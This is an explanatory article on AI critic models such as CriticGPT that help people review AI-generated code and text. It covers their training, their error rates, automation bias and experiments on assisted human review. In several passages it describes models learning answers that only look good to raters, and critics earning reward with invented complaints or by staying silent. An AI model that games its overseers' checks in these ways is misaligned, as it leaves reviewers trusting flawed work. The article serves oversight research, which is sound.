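# AI critique assistants for people who check AI-generated work

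## What a critique assistant does and how it can mislead

A critique assistant, or critic, is an AI model that reads a task and another model's answer and writes comments on what may be wrong with the answer. These comments make up a critique, a set of complaints that each claim a single flaw. A human reviewer then decides whether the work is acceptable. The best-known critic is CriticGPT, a model related to OpenAI's GPT-4. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it to comment on code written by ChatGPT, as they describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Similar models now comment on code changes in everyday software work, and others comment on scientific papers.

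### A small case: the file-path function

McAleese and colleagues illustrate the arrangement with a short programming task. ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory called `/safedir`. Its function converts the path to an absolute one (a path that starts from the top of the file system), uses `startswith()` to check whether the text of that path begins with `/safedir`, and refuses the file if it doesn't. The check looks sensible, and a hurried reviewer could easily approve it.

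CriticGPT quoted the line containing the check and commented that it was insecure because a user could bypass it with symbolic links or a similarly named directory. It recommended using `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method instead.

The complaint is correct. The check accepts `/safedir_backup/keys.txt` because the path begins with `/safedir`, even though the file is in a neighbouring directory. This mistake is common enough that CodeQL, a tool that scans code for security flaws, has a rule for the Java version, explained in *Partial path traversal vulnerability from remote*. *CVE-2026-34451 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the same kind of prefix check in a released developer kit for Anthropic's Claude, where a crafted path could reach a directory next to the one meant to confine the model. A later version of the kit fixed the flaw.

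Symbolic links are harder to handle. A symbolic link is a file system entry that points somewhere else, so `/safedir/link` may lead to the system's password file. ChatGPT's function uses `abspath`, which, according to the documentation of Python's *os.path* module, only tidies up the text of a path. A different function, `realpath`, follows links to their destination. The replacement in CriticGPT's comment compares paths directory by directory, which handles look-alike names, but it still uses the paths from `abspath`, so it doesn't follow symbolic links.

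| Requested path | Where the file really is | ChatGPT's check | The suggested `commonpath` check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | Inside | Allows | Allows |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | Outside | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/safedir_backup/keys.txt` | Outside | Allows (wrong) | Refuses |
| `/safedir/link`, pointing to `/etc/passwd` | Outside | Allows (wrong) | Allows (wrong) |

The comment describes two real holes, but the fix it spells out closes only one. A careful reviewer would notice this, or would at least follow up on the hint about a sturdier method. A reviewer who pastes in the suggested line and marks the item done will have safer code but wrongly believe the problem is fully fixed.

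### Why people want the help

Developers train models on human judgement, so poor judgement makes for poor training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate which of a model's answers are better, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

That loop measures whether a person thought an answer was good, not whether it was correct. If raters keep passing functions like the one above, training pushes the model towards writing more of them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model whose evaluators don't check carefully might learn to produce answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed. This can happen without the model intending it, because the flaws that survive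 training are the ones people are bad at seeing.

Many AI-generated answers are hard for people to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Someone asks a model whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. The model replies with the considerations on each side, such as the risks of stroke and internal bleeding. A layperson can't rate this reply, and even an experienced doctor would need time and close attention. Rating gets harder as models improve because, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) points out, the remaining mistakes are subtler.

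Volume is a separate problem because once coding systems write most of a program by themselves, the people responsible for it must accept or reject far more code than they can read closely. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in software work at OpenAI. Here the human judgement comes after training, when someone approves the change, but it can fail in the same way as judgement during training.

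The usual explanation for why another model's comments help is that checking a named flaw is easier than finding it. To find the hole in the file-path function unaided, a reviewer has to suspect the right line and then think of a directory name it would wrongly accept. A reviewer who has read the critique can create a directory called `/safedir_backup` and request a file in it to test whether the flaw is real. Saunders and colleagues treat this difference in difficulty as a key assumption of the approach, and it is a reasonable one.

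It doesn't always hold, though. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes several occasions when an AI comment on Trębacz's own old code seemed wrong, and it took about an hour of digging to find that it was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade such comments also had trouble, because they hadn't written the code. False complaints are probably harder to check than true ones, because one failing example is enough to confirm a true complaint, while dismissing a false one can mean making sure that no failing example exists. Where the critic has written nothing, the reviewer has to search for problems unaided.

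### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the wider aim scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of using a limited amount of human supervision well when training AI models. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. A critic could help with the first problem by saving a competent reviewer time, and with the second by showing a reviewer something they would never have seen on their own.

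Critique is one of several methods for improving a person's judgement. Another is debate, in which models argue for opposing answers before a judge. In self-correction, by contrast, a model uses criticism to revise its own answer, and a person may never read the criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) classes model-written critiques as a scalable-oversight method but cautions that critics can invent problems and so remain imperfect aids.

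Whether anyone practises scalable oversight yet depends on how the term is defined. Trębacz presents OpenAI's automated code review, which covers every code change in the company's internal repositories, as scalable oversight in practice. *Comprehension Audits* holds that no one has documented a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions, since an everyday tool that comments on code is more modest than a full protocol for supervising a stronger model's training. In 2024 OpenAI announced that it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its RLHF work, but Bengio and colleagues note that it is not publicly known how much developers use such help to train today's most advanced models.

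### Recall, precision and the complaints that waste time

A critic's quality can be measured by its recall, the share of real errors it finds, and its precision, the share of its complaints that are true. Improving one can worsen the other.

In an invented example, a model writes a program with 10 errors that matter, and a critic makes 12 complaints about it. Six complaints each identify a different one of these errors, two are true but trivial, and four describe flaws that do not exist.

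- Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%.
- Precision is 8 out of 12, or about 67%.

The two trivial complaints are nitpicks, meaning they are true but too minor to matter. For the file-path function, a nitpick might be that the code comments only restate the lines beneath them. Nitpicks count as true, so they raise the precision figure while using up the reviewer's patience. Only half of the critic's 12 complaints were both true and important enough to be worth reading.

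The four false ones are spurious complaints, which McAleese and colleagues call hallucinated bugs. They can be plausible. For example, a false complaint might be that a user could escape from `/safedir` by asking for `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, where the two dots mean "go up one level". This classic attack has worked on many real programs, but this function stops it because `abspath` collapses the dots before the check runs, and the result, `/etc/passwd`, doesn't begin with `/safedir`. A reviewer who half-remembers the attack and doesn't run the code may well believe the complaint.

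Precision is easier to estimate than recall in ordinary work, because someone can judge each complaint individually. Estimating recall requires knowing how many errors the work contains, which normally nobody knows. Researchers often get around this by adding errors to the work on purpose, called seeded errors, and checking whether the checker finds them. But seeded errors may not resemble the ones a model makes by itself.

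Both numbers also apply to the reviewer, and to the reviewer and critic as a team. The team's recall matters most, and the critic's recall alone doesn't determine it, because the reviewer may reject a true complaint or find an error that the critic missed.

### Automation bias

People had trouble with automated helpers long before language models. Airlines, power stations and hospitals brought in automated aids partly to reduce human error, but Skitka warns in *Automation*, a report for NASA, that these aids may create new kinds of human error. The underlying tendency is called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means they rely on the machine's signal instead of checking for themselves.

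The bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite other information that contradicts it. Separating these two kinds of commission error is useful because a reminder to check would do little for someone who has already checked and still follows the aid.

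A critic is a fairly close relative of the alert systems that warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions, to which *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* applies the same two categories. For the file-path function they would look like this:

- **Omission error.** The critic returns a clean review, meaning a report with no complaints, or perhaps just a nitpick about the code comments. The reviewer, who would have stopped at the `startswith()` line when working alone, approves the function.
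- **Commission error.** The critic makes the spurious complaint about the two dots. The reviewer believes it and marks the function down for a flaw it doesn't have, or has someone rewrite a part that worked.

The suggested `commonpath` repair falls somewhere between the two. The reviewer makes a commission error by following advice that is wrong about links, but this leaves a flaw in the code, as an omission error usually does.

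A missed flaw counts as an omission error only if the reviewer missed it because the assistant didn't flag it. If the reviewer would have missed it anyway, the assistant's silence did no harm. Showing that the silence caused harm requires comparing people who have the assistant with people who don't, on the same problems. Showing over-reliance requires the same comparison, because over-reliance means depending on the assistant so much that, when it is wrong or silent, the reviewer does worse than they would alone. Agreeing with the assistant most of the time isn't evidence of over-reliance, since the assistant may be right most of the time.

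A critique assistant can also raise false alarms. Older research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that these often lead people to stop using an aid, and a reviewer tired of false complaints may skip a valid one.

Much of what psychologists know about automation bias comes from aids that recommend an action or a verdict. The closest equivalent in AI-assisted checking is an answer assistant, which offers the reviewer candidate answers or verdicts. A critic lists flaws instead, which should leave more of the judging to the person, so findings about answer assistants may not apply to critics. But a clean review, one that lists no flaws, is easy to read as a verdict. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk of their own code reviewer because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

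Reviewers tend to have different blind spots, so some of their errors cancel out across a large set of ratings. If they all consult the same critic, they may all share its blind spots. McAleese and colleagues say their own method may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could make RLHF worse.

To see what is at stake, go back to the program with 10 errors. Say that the reviewer, working alone, would find five of them: three of the six that the critic flags and two of the four that it misses. Assume also that the reviewer accepts every true complaint. If *r* is the critic's recall and *u* is the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer still finds, then

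team recall = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

A reviewer who uses the critic and searches as hard as before catches 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of the errors, or eight. One who only works through the complaints has *u* = 0 and catches six. That is still more than the five caught without the critic, so the critic looks like a success, but the reviewer has missed two errors they would have caught alone. With a weaker critic that finds only four of the 10, the reviewer who stops searching catches four, which is worse than having no critic.

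The value of *u* in that sum is unknown. People use a critic because reviewers miss things. Once reviewers depend on it, how does their own search for errors change, and what happens to the errors the critic misses or gets wrong?

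## Training a model to find flaws

The errors a critic misses depend a good deal on its training examples and on what its developers rewarded it for writing. OpenAI researchers developed two early training methods. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to imitate criticism that people had written. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues rewarded a model for criticism that people rated highly, mostly on code where people had deliberately inserted bugs. Developers have since automated much of that human work, and many critics can now open files and run the code they review.

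### Imitating human critics

The 2022 models mainly summarized one aspect of a short text. One question asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve. The answer described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Around questions like this, Saunders and colleagues built a set of linked tasks:

- Answer the question.
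- Say whether an answer contains flaws.
- Write a critique of an answer.
- Judge whether a critique is valid and helpful.
- Write a better answer, with or without a critique to work from.

Most of these tasks start from something a model has written, so the researchers collected human examples in rounds, and after each round they trained a model on all the examples so far. Labellers first wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries. They then marked the resulting model's summaries as flawed or not, criticized them and wrote improved versions. Once a model could write critiques, labellers judged whether they were helpful.

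The method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict what a person wrote when given the same input. The model therefore learned to write the sort of critique a labeller would write. If labellers tended to overlook some kind of flaw, the model would have had few examples of critiques that pointed it out. The model also learned to predict whether a labeller would find a critique helpful, but the training did not directly reward it for writing helpful ones.

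A single model learned all the tasks, so the critic should know about any mistake that the answering model knew about. It also had to produce a critique whenever someone asked for one, even if the answer was perfect. The yes-or-no tasks offered a way round this. From the probabilities that the model gave to the words "yes" and "no", the researchers computed a score:

score = Pr(yes) / (Pr(yes) + Pr(no))

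If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the answer would score 0.75 for containing a flaw. A low score is a reason not to ask for a critique. The same calculation on the helpfulness task can filter out bad critiques after they are written.

For a few artificial tasks, such as adding two six-digit numbers, the researchers needed no labellers because a program could compute the right sum and identify the wrong digit. They also made sure that exactly half the answers in the flaw-spotting examples were wrong. Training for later critics relies heavily on automatic labels and on this even mix of good and bad work.

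### CriticGPT and seeded bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF, much as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, on short pieces of mostly Python code. Most of the training data contained seeded errors, and the work went like this:

1. A contractor edited code from ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug, then wrote an explanation of it as though they had just caught it in code review.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
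3. The same contractor compared four critiques of the code, three from models and one made up of their own explanations. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the seeded bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how good it was overall.
4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
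5. They then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

In the finished system, a search procedure also chose among candidate critiques, which let the researchers control how long they were.

The researchers didn't strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Twice they gave contractors a newer critic to beat, so much of the data contains bugs that contractors had tried to hide from an early CriticGPT. To check whether the edits had left an obvious giveaway, the researchers trained separate models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that there wasn't one.

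Paying people to break code is useful because, although ChatGPT makes plenty of mistakes by itself, nobody has a list of them. A contractor who compares two critiques of ordinary code has to work out which claims are true, and may not notice a serious problem that both critiques miss. Often the code has no serious problem, and then the reward model learns little from the comparison about finding one.

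A known bug gives the rater something to check critiques against. In the file-path function, a rater who knows about the look-alike directory can see at once which critique found it. CriticGPT's critique also faulted the function for opening files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues concede that the critique overstated its lesser points. A rater with no known bug to look for could easily give a high mark to a critique full of such complaints.

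Contractors who rated the critiques agreed with each other more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was ordinary ChatGPT output with low ratings, but they agreed much more often when the code had a deliberately inserted bug.

When the researchers left the seeded bugs out of the training, the resulting critics were far worse at finding both seeded and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model. They used GPT-4 in place of human raters for this test and didn't repeat it with people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The improvement on natural bugs is still encouraging, because it means that training on seeded bugs carried over to some extent.

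Training on bugs that contractors had planted didn't carry over completely to natural bugs. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than the natural ones in the comparison set, although a person had already caught every bug in that set, which would make them easier to find than a fair sample of ChatGPT's mistakes. More worryingly, McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. It may therefore fail to mention a type of flaw simply because contractors seldom thought of planting it, and a reviewer can't see this from a critique.

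This also affects how to interpret the paper's estimate that a model would need about 30 times more computing power for pre-training to match CriticGPT by size alone. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model. The researchers reached this estimate by extending the trend that larger models miss fewer bugs, even without special training as critics.

The researchers call the factor of 30 a naive extrapolation, and it applies to seeded bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search procedure was sometimes less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT, which had more training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a ChatGPT model with a similar amount of training. Training a model specifically as a critic does seem to help, but the factor of 30 probably overstates the gain on everyday mistakes.

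### Letting models plant the errors

Collecting CriticGPT's data took several months, and people don't make quite the same mistakes as models. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs instead. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for mathematics, training two copies of a small language model to play against each other. A "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step in a solution to include a mistake, and a critic judges whether the step is right. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser gets −1.

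The game works only if the altered step is wrong. To test this, another model finished the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The researchers kept a pair of steps only if the original led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never did. They also gave the critic correct steps to judge, so that it couldn't win by objecting to everything.

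On ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which people have marked the errors, the critic's average accuracy on right and wrong steps rose from 70.8% to 77.7% over two rounds. On DeltaBench, which contains longer chains of reasoning, the average rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but the share of wrong steps that the critic caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The average still rose because the critic objected to far fewer correct steps. The version from before the game would have been better for someone who mainly wanted to catch errors.

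The errors also need to be hard enough to challenge the critic. After the first round, the generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got the better result by pairing the generator with the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. The one-in-three rule for CriticGPT's contractors served much the same purpose.

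An easier way to seed errors is to make small mechanical changes to correct programs, such as swapping one comparison for another or shifting a limit by one. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a collection of 7,358 such bugs, each making a program fail at least one test. About three-quarters went into training. The model must either declare a program correct or supply an input that makes the program go wrong. A computer can check that input by running both the program and the original on it and comparing the results. Half the training programs are correct, so the model doesn't learn to call everything buggy.

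The details of such a reward affect when the model keeps quiet. Here, declaring a program correct earns 0.3 whether or not it is correct, a working counterexample earns an amount *r*, and a failed counterexample earns nothing. If the model expects its counterexample to work with probability *q*, it should offer one only when

*q* × *r* > 0.3

With *r* set to 1, the model would need at least a 30% chance of success. A model that is fairly sure there is a bug but can't identify it gets a higher reward by declaring the program correct. The result would look to a reviewer just like a review of correct code.

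Mechanical bugs are plentiful but artificial, and bugs invented by models can be unrealistic too. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) shows that a model trained only to make tests fail can drift towards such bugs, and proposes tying it to a set of reference bugs. That work trains models to repair code, but practising on unrealistic bugs would presumably make a critic worse as well.

### Rewarding the complaint as well as the verdict

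Many recent critic models are first fine-tuned on written critiques and then trained with reinforcement learning. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to address shallow critiques. In that study, small models asked to check maths solutions tended to repeat the solution's reasoning and then approve it.

To make better training examples, the researchers had a larger model criticize each step of a solution, then either criticize the step again using a different approach or look for faults in its first critique. They merged the two critiques and kept only solutions for which the final judgement on every step matched human labels. In the data they kept, the second critique corrected 565 of the 4,100 first judgements on wrong steps.

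Fine-tuning on about 4,500 of these long critiques raised a small model's average score from 34.1 to 54.1. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 67.1 with 40,700 human-labelled solutions, or to 63.5 with 14,200 automatically labelled ones. The automatic labels gave nearly three-quarters of the gain that the human labels did, with about a third of the data.

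*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a small critic that checks whether an answer misreads a table. When its developers skipped the first stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, the critic produced malformed output with repeated judgement tags. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's critiques fixed the format. *SWE-Critix* (2026) applies the two stages to a model that judges the work of coding agents. Of its training data, 91.3% has only the results of automatic tests, and the rest has written reasoning to imitate.

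These rewards depend on the critic's verdict. DeepCritic, for example, earns its reward by naming the first wrong step, whatever reasons it gives. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out what can go wrong. Their critic reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and gives it a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the reward depended on the format and on how close the critic's grade *s′* came to an expert's grade *s*:

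score reward = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|

If a proof deserves a grade of 0 because it divides by zero near the end, a critic that gives it a 0 earns full marks, even if it misses that error and invents a gap in the second line. The critic receives no penalty for the false complaint, which would send a human reviewer to the wrong place.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, which they call a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems in a critique exist and justify the grade. They trained it on critiques that experts had rated. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a critique with made-up problems could earn no reward even if its grade was right. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the gain may come from the critic learning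 what the meta-verifier accepts. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) raises the same doubt. It trains its critic by comparing the critic's output with errors that experts marked, but it uses the same grading prompt for both the training reward and the test score.

In the last two rounds of training DeepSeekMath-V2, automatic labelling replaced human experts. The critic examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of them, the proof got full marks. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if the critic misses a flaw on every attempt, the flawed proof will enter the next round of training labelled as correct, and nothing in the automatic process would reveal the mistake.

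Checking that complaints are true doesn't stop a critic from making one safe complaint and ignoring everything else. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by training a small model to criticize machine-learning papers and rewarding it for precision and recall together. Precision is the share of the critic's complaints that are true and cast real doubt on one of the paper's main claims, so a nitpick lowers it. Recall is the share of known serious concerns, drawn from both human and AI reviews, that the critic raises.

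The reward is the harmonic mean of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which stays low if either is low. A critic with 90% precision and 10% recall has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. Ryu and colleagues also trained versions with one part of the reward missing to see what each part did.

| Reward during training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% |
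| No reward for recall | 65.0% | 10.3% |
| No check that complaints are true | 13.1% | 53.0% |
| No check that complaints matter | 52.8% | 35.2% |

The critic raised only a tenth of the known concerns when it was trained without a reward for recall. Without a check on whether its complaints were true, it raised about as many known concerns as the full version but also made many bad complaints. Claude Opus 5, a much larger model guided only by a prompt, reached 73.8% recall and 29.3% precision. The small trained critic had higher precision but lower recall. GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and graded these results, which might have favoured the trained critic, but the critic still had the best combined score when a Gemini model did the grading.

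Other developers reward a critic for the revisions its critique leads to. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a criticism only if it identifies a real weakness, the writing model acts on it, and the new draft improves on that point. This suits a model revising its own work better than it suits a human reviewer. The critic would get no reward for reporting a fatal flaw that the writing model can't fix, and that may be the flaw the reviewer most needs to know about.

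### Critics that can look around

CriticGPT received a question and a short answer. It couldn't open other files, and many bugs depend on them. For instance, the danger of the symbolic-link hole in the file-path function depends on whether users can create links inside `/safedir`, which the function's code doesn't show.

Many of today's critics are general models prompted to review work, running inside software that lets them search a repository (all of a project's files) and execute commands. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that GPT-5 found many important problems when given only the changed lines, but also raised many false alarms. When they gave a GPT-5 model access to the repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. They added both abilities at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Training a model specifically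 for code review improved the results further.

A developer could also paste in extra files that seem relevant, but this seems to work less well. In error cases from *AACR-Bench* (2026), automatic search often retrieved code that had little to do with the problem, and the critic reliably caught only issues visible in the change itself, such as spelling mistakes. A critic that can look things up as it works is more likely to find the right file.

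Trębacz and colleagues also warn against using one critic for every purpose. A critic that scores code while a code-writing model is being trained can have extra information about the task, and its false alarms do limited harm. But a critic that comments on a person's code often has to guess what the person intended, and people stop using it if it is wrong too often. OpenAI therefore treats training its code reviewer as a separate task.

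More recent measurements show that prompted critics have improved. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked different models to review 1,000 past code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had later confirmed, but the models weren't told this. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the known bugs in its top five complaints, while Claude Opus 4.6, which was about five months older, identified 47.7%. These figures measure only recall, because a list of known bugs can't show how many of the other complaints were spurious.

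The critics spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and ran code in only 8%. Running code sometimes helped. In one case Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program under review and found that the program could extract an identifier from only two of the nine livestream pages tested. Other models had missed the bug.

Access to the right file is not enough, though. Across the six strongest models, the critic opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and flagged something in it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Bugs visible in the changed lines were much easier to find. On another 800 changes from two large company repositories, where fewer bugs were visible there, performance fell by up to 25.5%.

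Some of the failures happened because the models relied on the code's description of itself. In one task, all the models approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated what the condition was meant to do. In another, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. The same comment could easily mislead a hurried human reviewer, and the critic would then offer no protection.

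## Do reviewers find more flaws with a critic's help?

A critic's complaints help only if the reviewer accepts the true ones and rejects the rest. In two experiments at OpenAI, people who reviewed AI-generated work with a critic found more flaws than people who reviewed it without one. It is much less clear that they found anything the critic hadn't already listed.

### Eight suggestions for each summary

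Saunders and colleagues had labellers read a short summary of some aspect of a longer text and write down as many different complaints about the summary as they could. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. Labellers had no time limit and read only as much of the text as they needed.

Half of the labellers worked alone. The other half saw up to eight complaints from the critic, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. They could click a button to copy a complaint into their list and then edit it.

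The model that wrote the critiques also wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest, some doing an honest job and others planting a flaw that would be hard to spot. Six labellers worked on each question, one with the critic and one without for each of the three kinds of summary.

Labellers with the critic's help found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. They complained about 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54%, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Minor complaints and complaints about omissions increased the most, but labellers also found more major and critical flaws.

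Labellers could list more flaws just because they accepted false suggestions. The misleading summaries allow a partial check, because the writer of each one knew which flaw they had planted. The researchers asked these writers whether each labeller had found the planted flaw and whether the labeller's other complaints were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
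| Labellers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid complaints that were also new | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The first two gains are well outside the margins of error. The gain in new complaints is small enough to be chance.

The last row shows that the share of complaints rejected stayed about the same with the critic, but reviewers listed more complaints, so the number rejected rose from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39. Finding more flaws is probably worth the extra rejected complaints if someone else will check the list, but less so if each complaint automatically lowers the answer's rating.

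Labellers rejected most of the complaints they saw, although they edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied, which might suggest that they accepted complaints without checking them. In an earlier trial, labellers who were shown eight suggestions ended up with only 1.31 complaints on average, including any they wrote themselves. Raters had also found the critic's complaints less helpful than human ones, so accepting everything would probably have lowered the share of valid complaints.

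That earlier trial also measured time. Labellers working alone spent 6.27 minutes and found 0.74 flaws. With four suggestions they spent 5.82 minutes and found 1.06, and with eight they spent 6.26 minutes and found 1.31. Labellers therefore found more flaws with the critic's help but saved little or no time.

The experiment's main weakness is that the task was easy. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI, 2022) acknowledges that people understand summaries well and need only about 10 minutes to evaluate one. The labellers could presumably have found many of the flaws by reading more carefully, so the critic may mostly have made up for a lack of patience. The result may not apply to reviewers who lack the knowledge to judge the work.

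### Fifty minutes with a pre-filled review

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a harder task, reviewing code from ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per item. They could run the code and look things up in reference manuals. In assisted reviews, the form came filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which contractors could keep, edit or delete, and they could add their own.

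Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. Nobody rated their own work.

On bugs that contractors had planted, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more than unaided human reviewers did, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. Raters were judging the whole critique, including its style, so CriticGPT didn't necessarily find more bugs in 63% of cases.

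After reading some of the reviews, McAleese and colleagues concluded that experienced programmers did poorly, despite having 50 minutes to spend, mainly because people working alone made fewer comments. The second reason was missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the third was that some planted bugs were hard to find. Part of the critic's lead may therefore come from people writing short reviews, which better instructions might fix.

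With a pre-filled review, contractors often kept a comment unchanged and often deleted one. They edited comments less, and they seldom added their own.

### The 60% headline

OpenAI announced in 2024 that people who used CriticGPT to review code outperformed people without help 60% of the time. This figure is again a preference rate. A second contractor preferred the assisted review to an unaided one in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

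An employer would also want to know how the critic does without the contractor. Here are the two results on natural bugs, each measured against a person working alone:

- CriticGPT by itself won 62.8% of comparisons.
- A contractor with CriticGPT won 60.4%.

The gap between them could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign here that raters liked the review more when a programmer worked with the critic.

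Raters also judged how comprehensive each critique was, meaning whether it left out any clear and severe problem. Teams of a programmer and CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The programmers helped by reducing spurious complaints and nitpicks. People working alone made the fewest of these, CriticGPT made many more, and the teams fell in between.

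So the critic found most of the flaws the teams reported and the person removed some of its bad comments, which fits with contractors often deleting comments and rarely adding any. This filtering helped, because at a similar rate of spurious complaints, the teams were more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone, whichever balance of recall and precision the researchers chose for it.

Contractors with CriticGPT still submitted more spurious complaints and nitpicks than contractors without it, so they must have failed to filter out some of the critic's bad comments. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems that CriticGPT had invented.

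It is less clear why the teams weren't more comprehensive than the critic. Contractors may have found almost nothing new, or they may have found a few extra bugs but deleted a few valid complaints, and the ratings can't distinguish between these possibilities. The ratings may also have missed some human contributions, because the rater had a description of one known bug and had to recognize any others unaided.

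Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that researchers should routinely check whether assisted people do better than someone who simply defers to the model. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was stronger alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was stronger. Few of these experiments probably involved anything like a critic, but CriticGPT's results look similar.

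*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, a 2026 study of court cases, found that people using an AI assistant generally did better than the assistant alone, even though the assistant alone did better than unaided people on every requirement they checked. People using the assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some of them. Because it gave recommendations, it was an answer assistant rather than a critic.

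In a team, a person can contribute knowledge that the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with encouraging results and found that such knowledge had probably contributed to those results. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. CriticGPT's contractors, by contrast, sometimes didn't know the library that the code used.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

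McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had already rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of cases, that contractor agreed that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

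The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a second look at "flawless" answers that weren't selected this way. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that the critic made people four times better at spotting bad answers.

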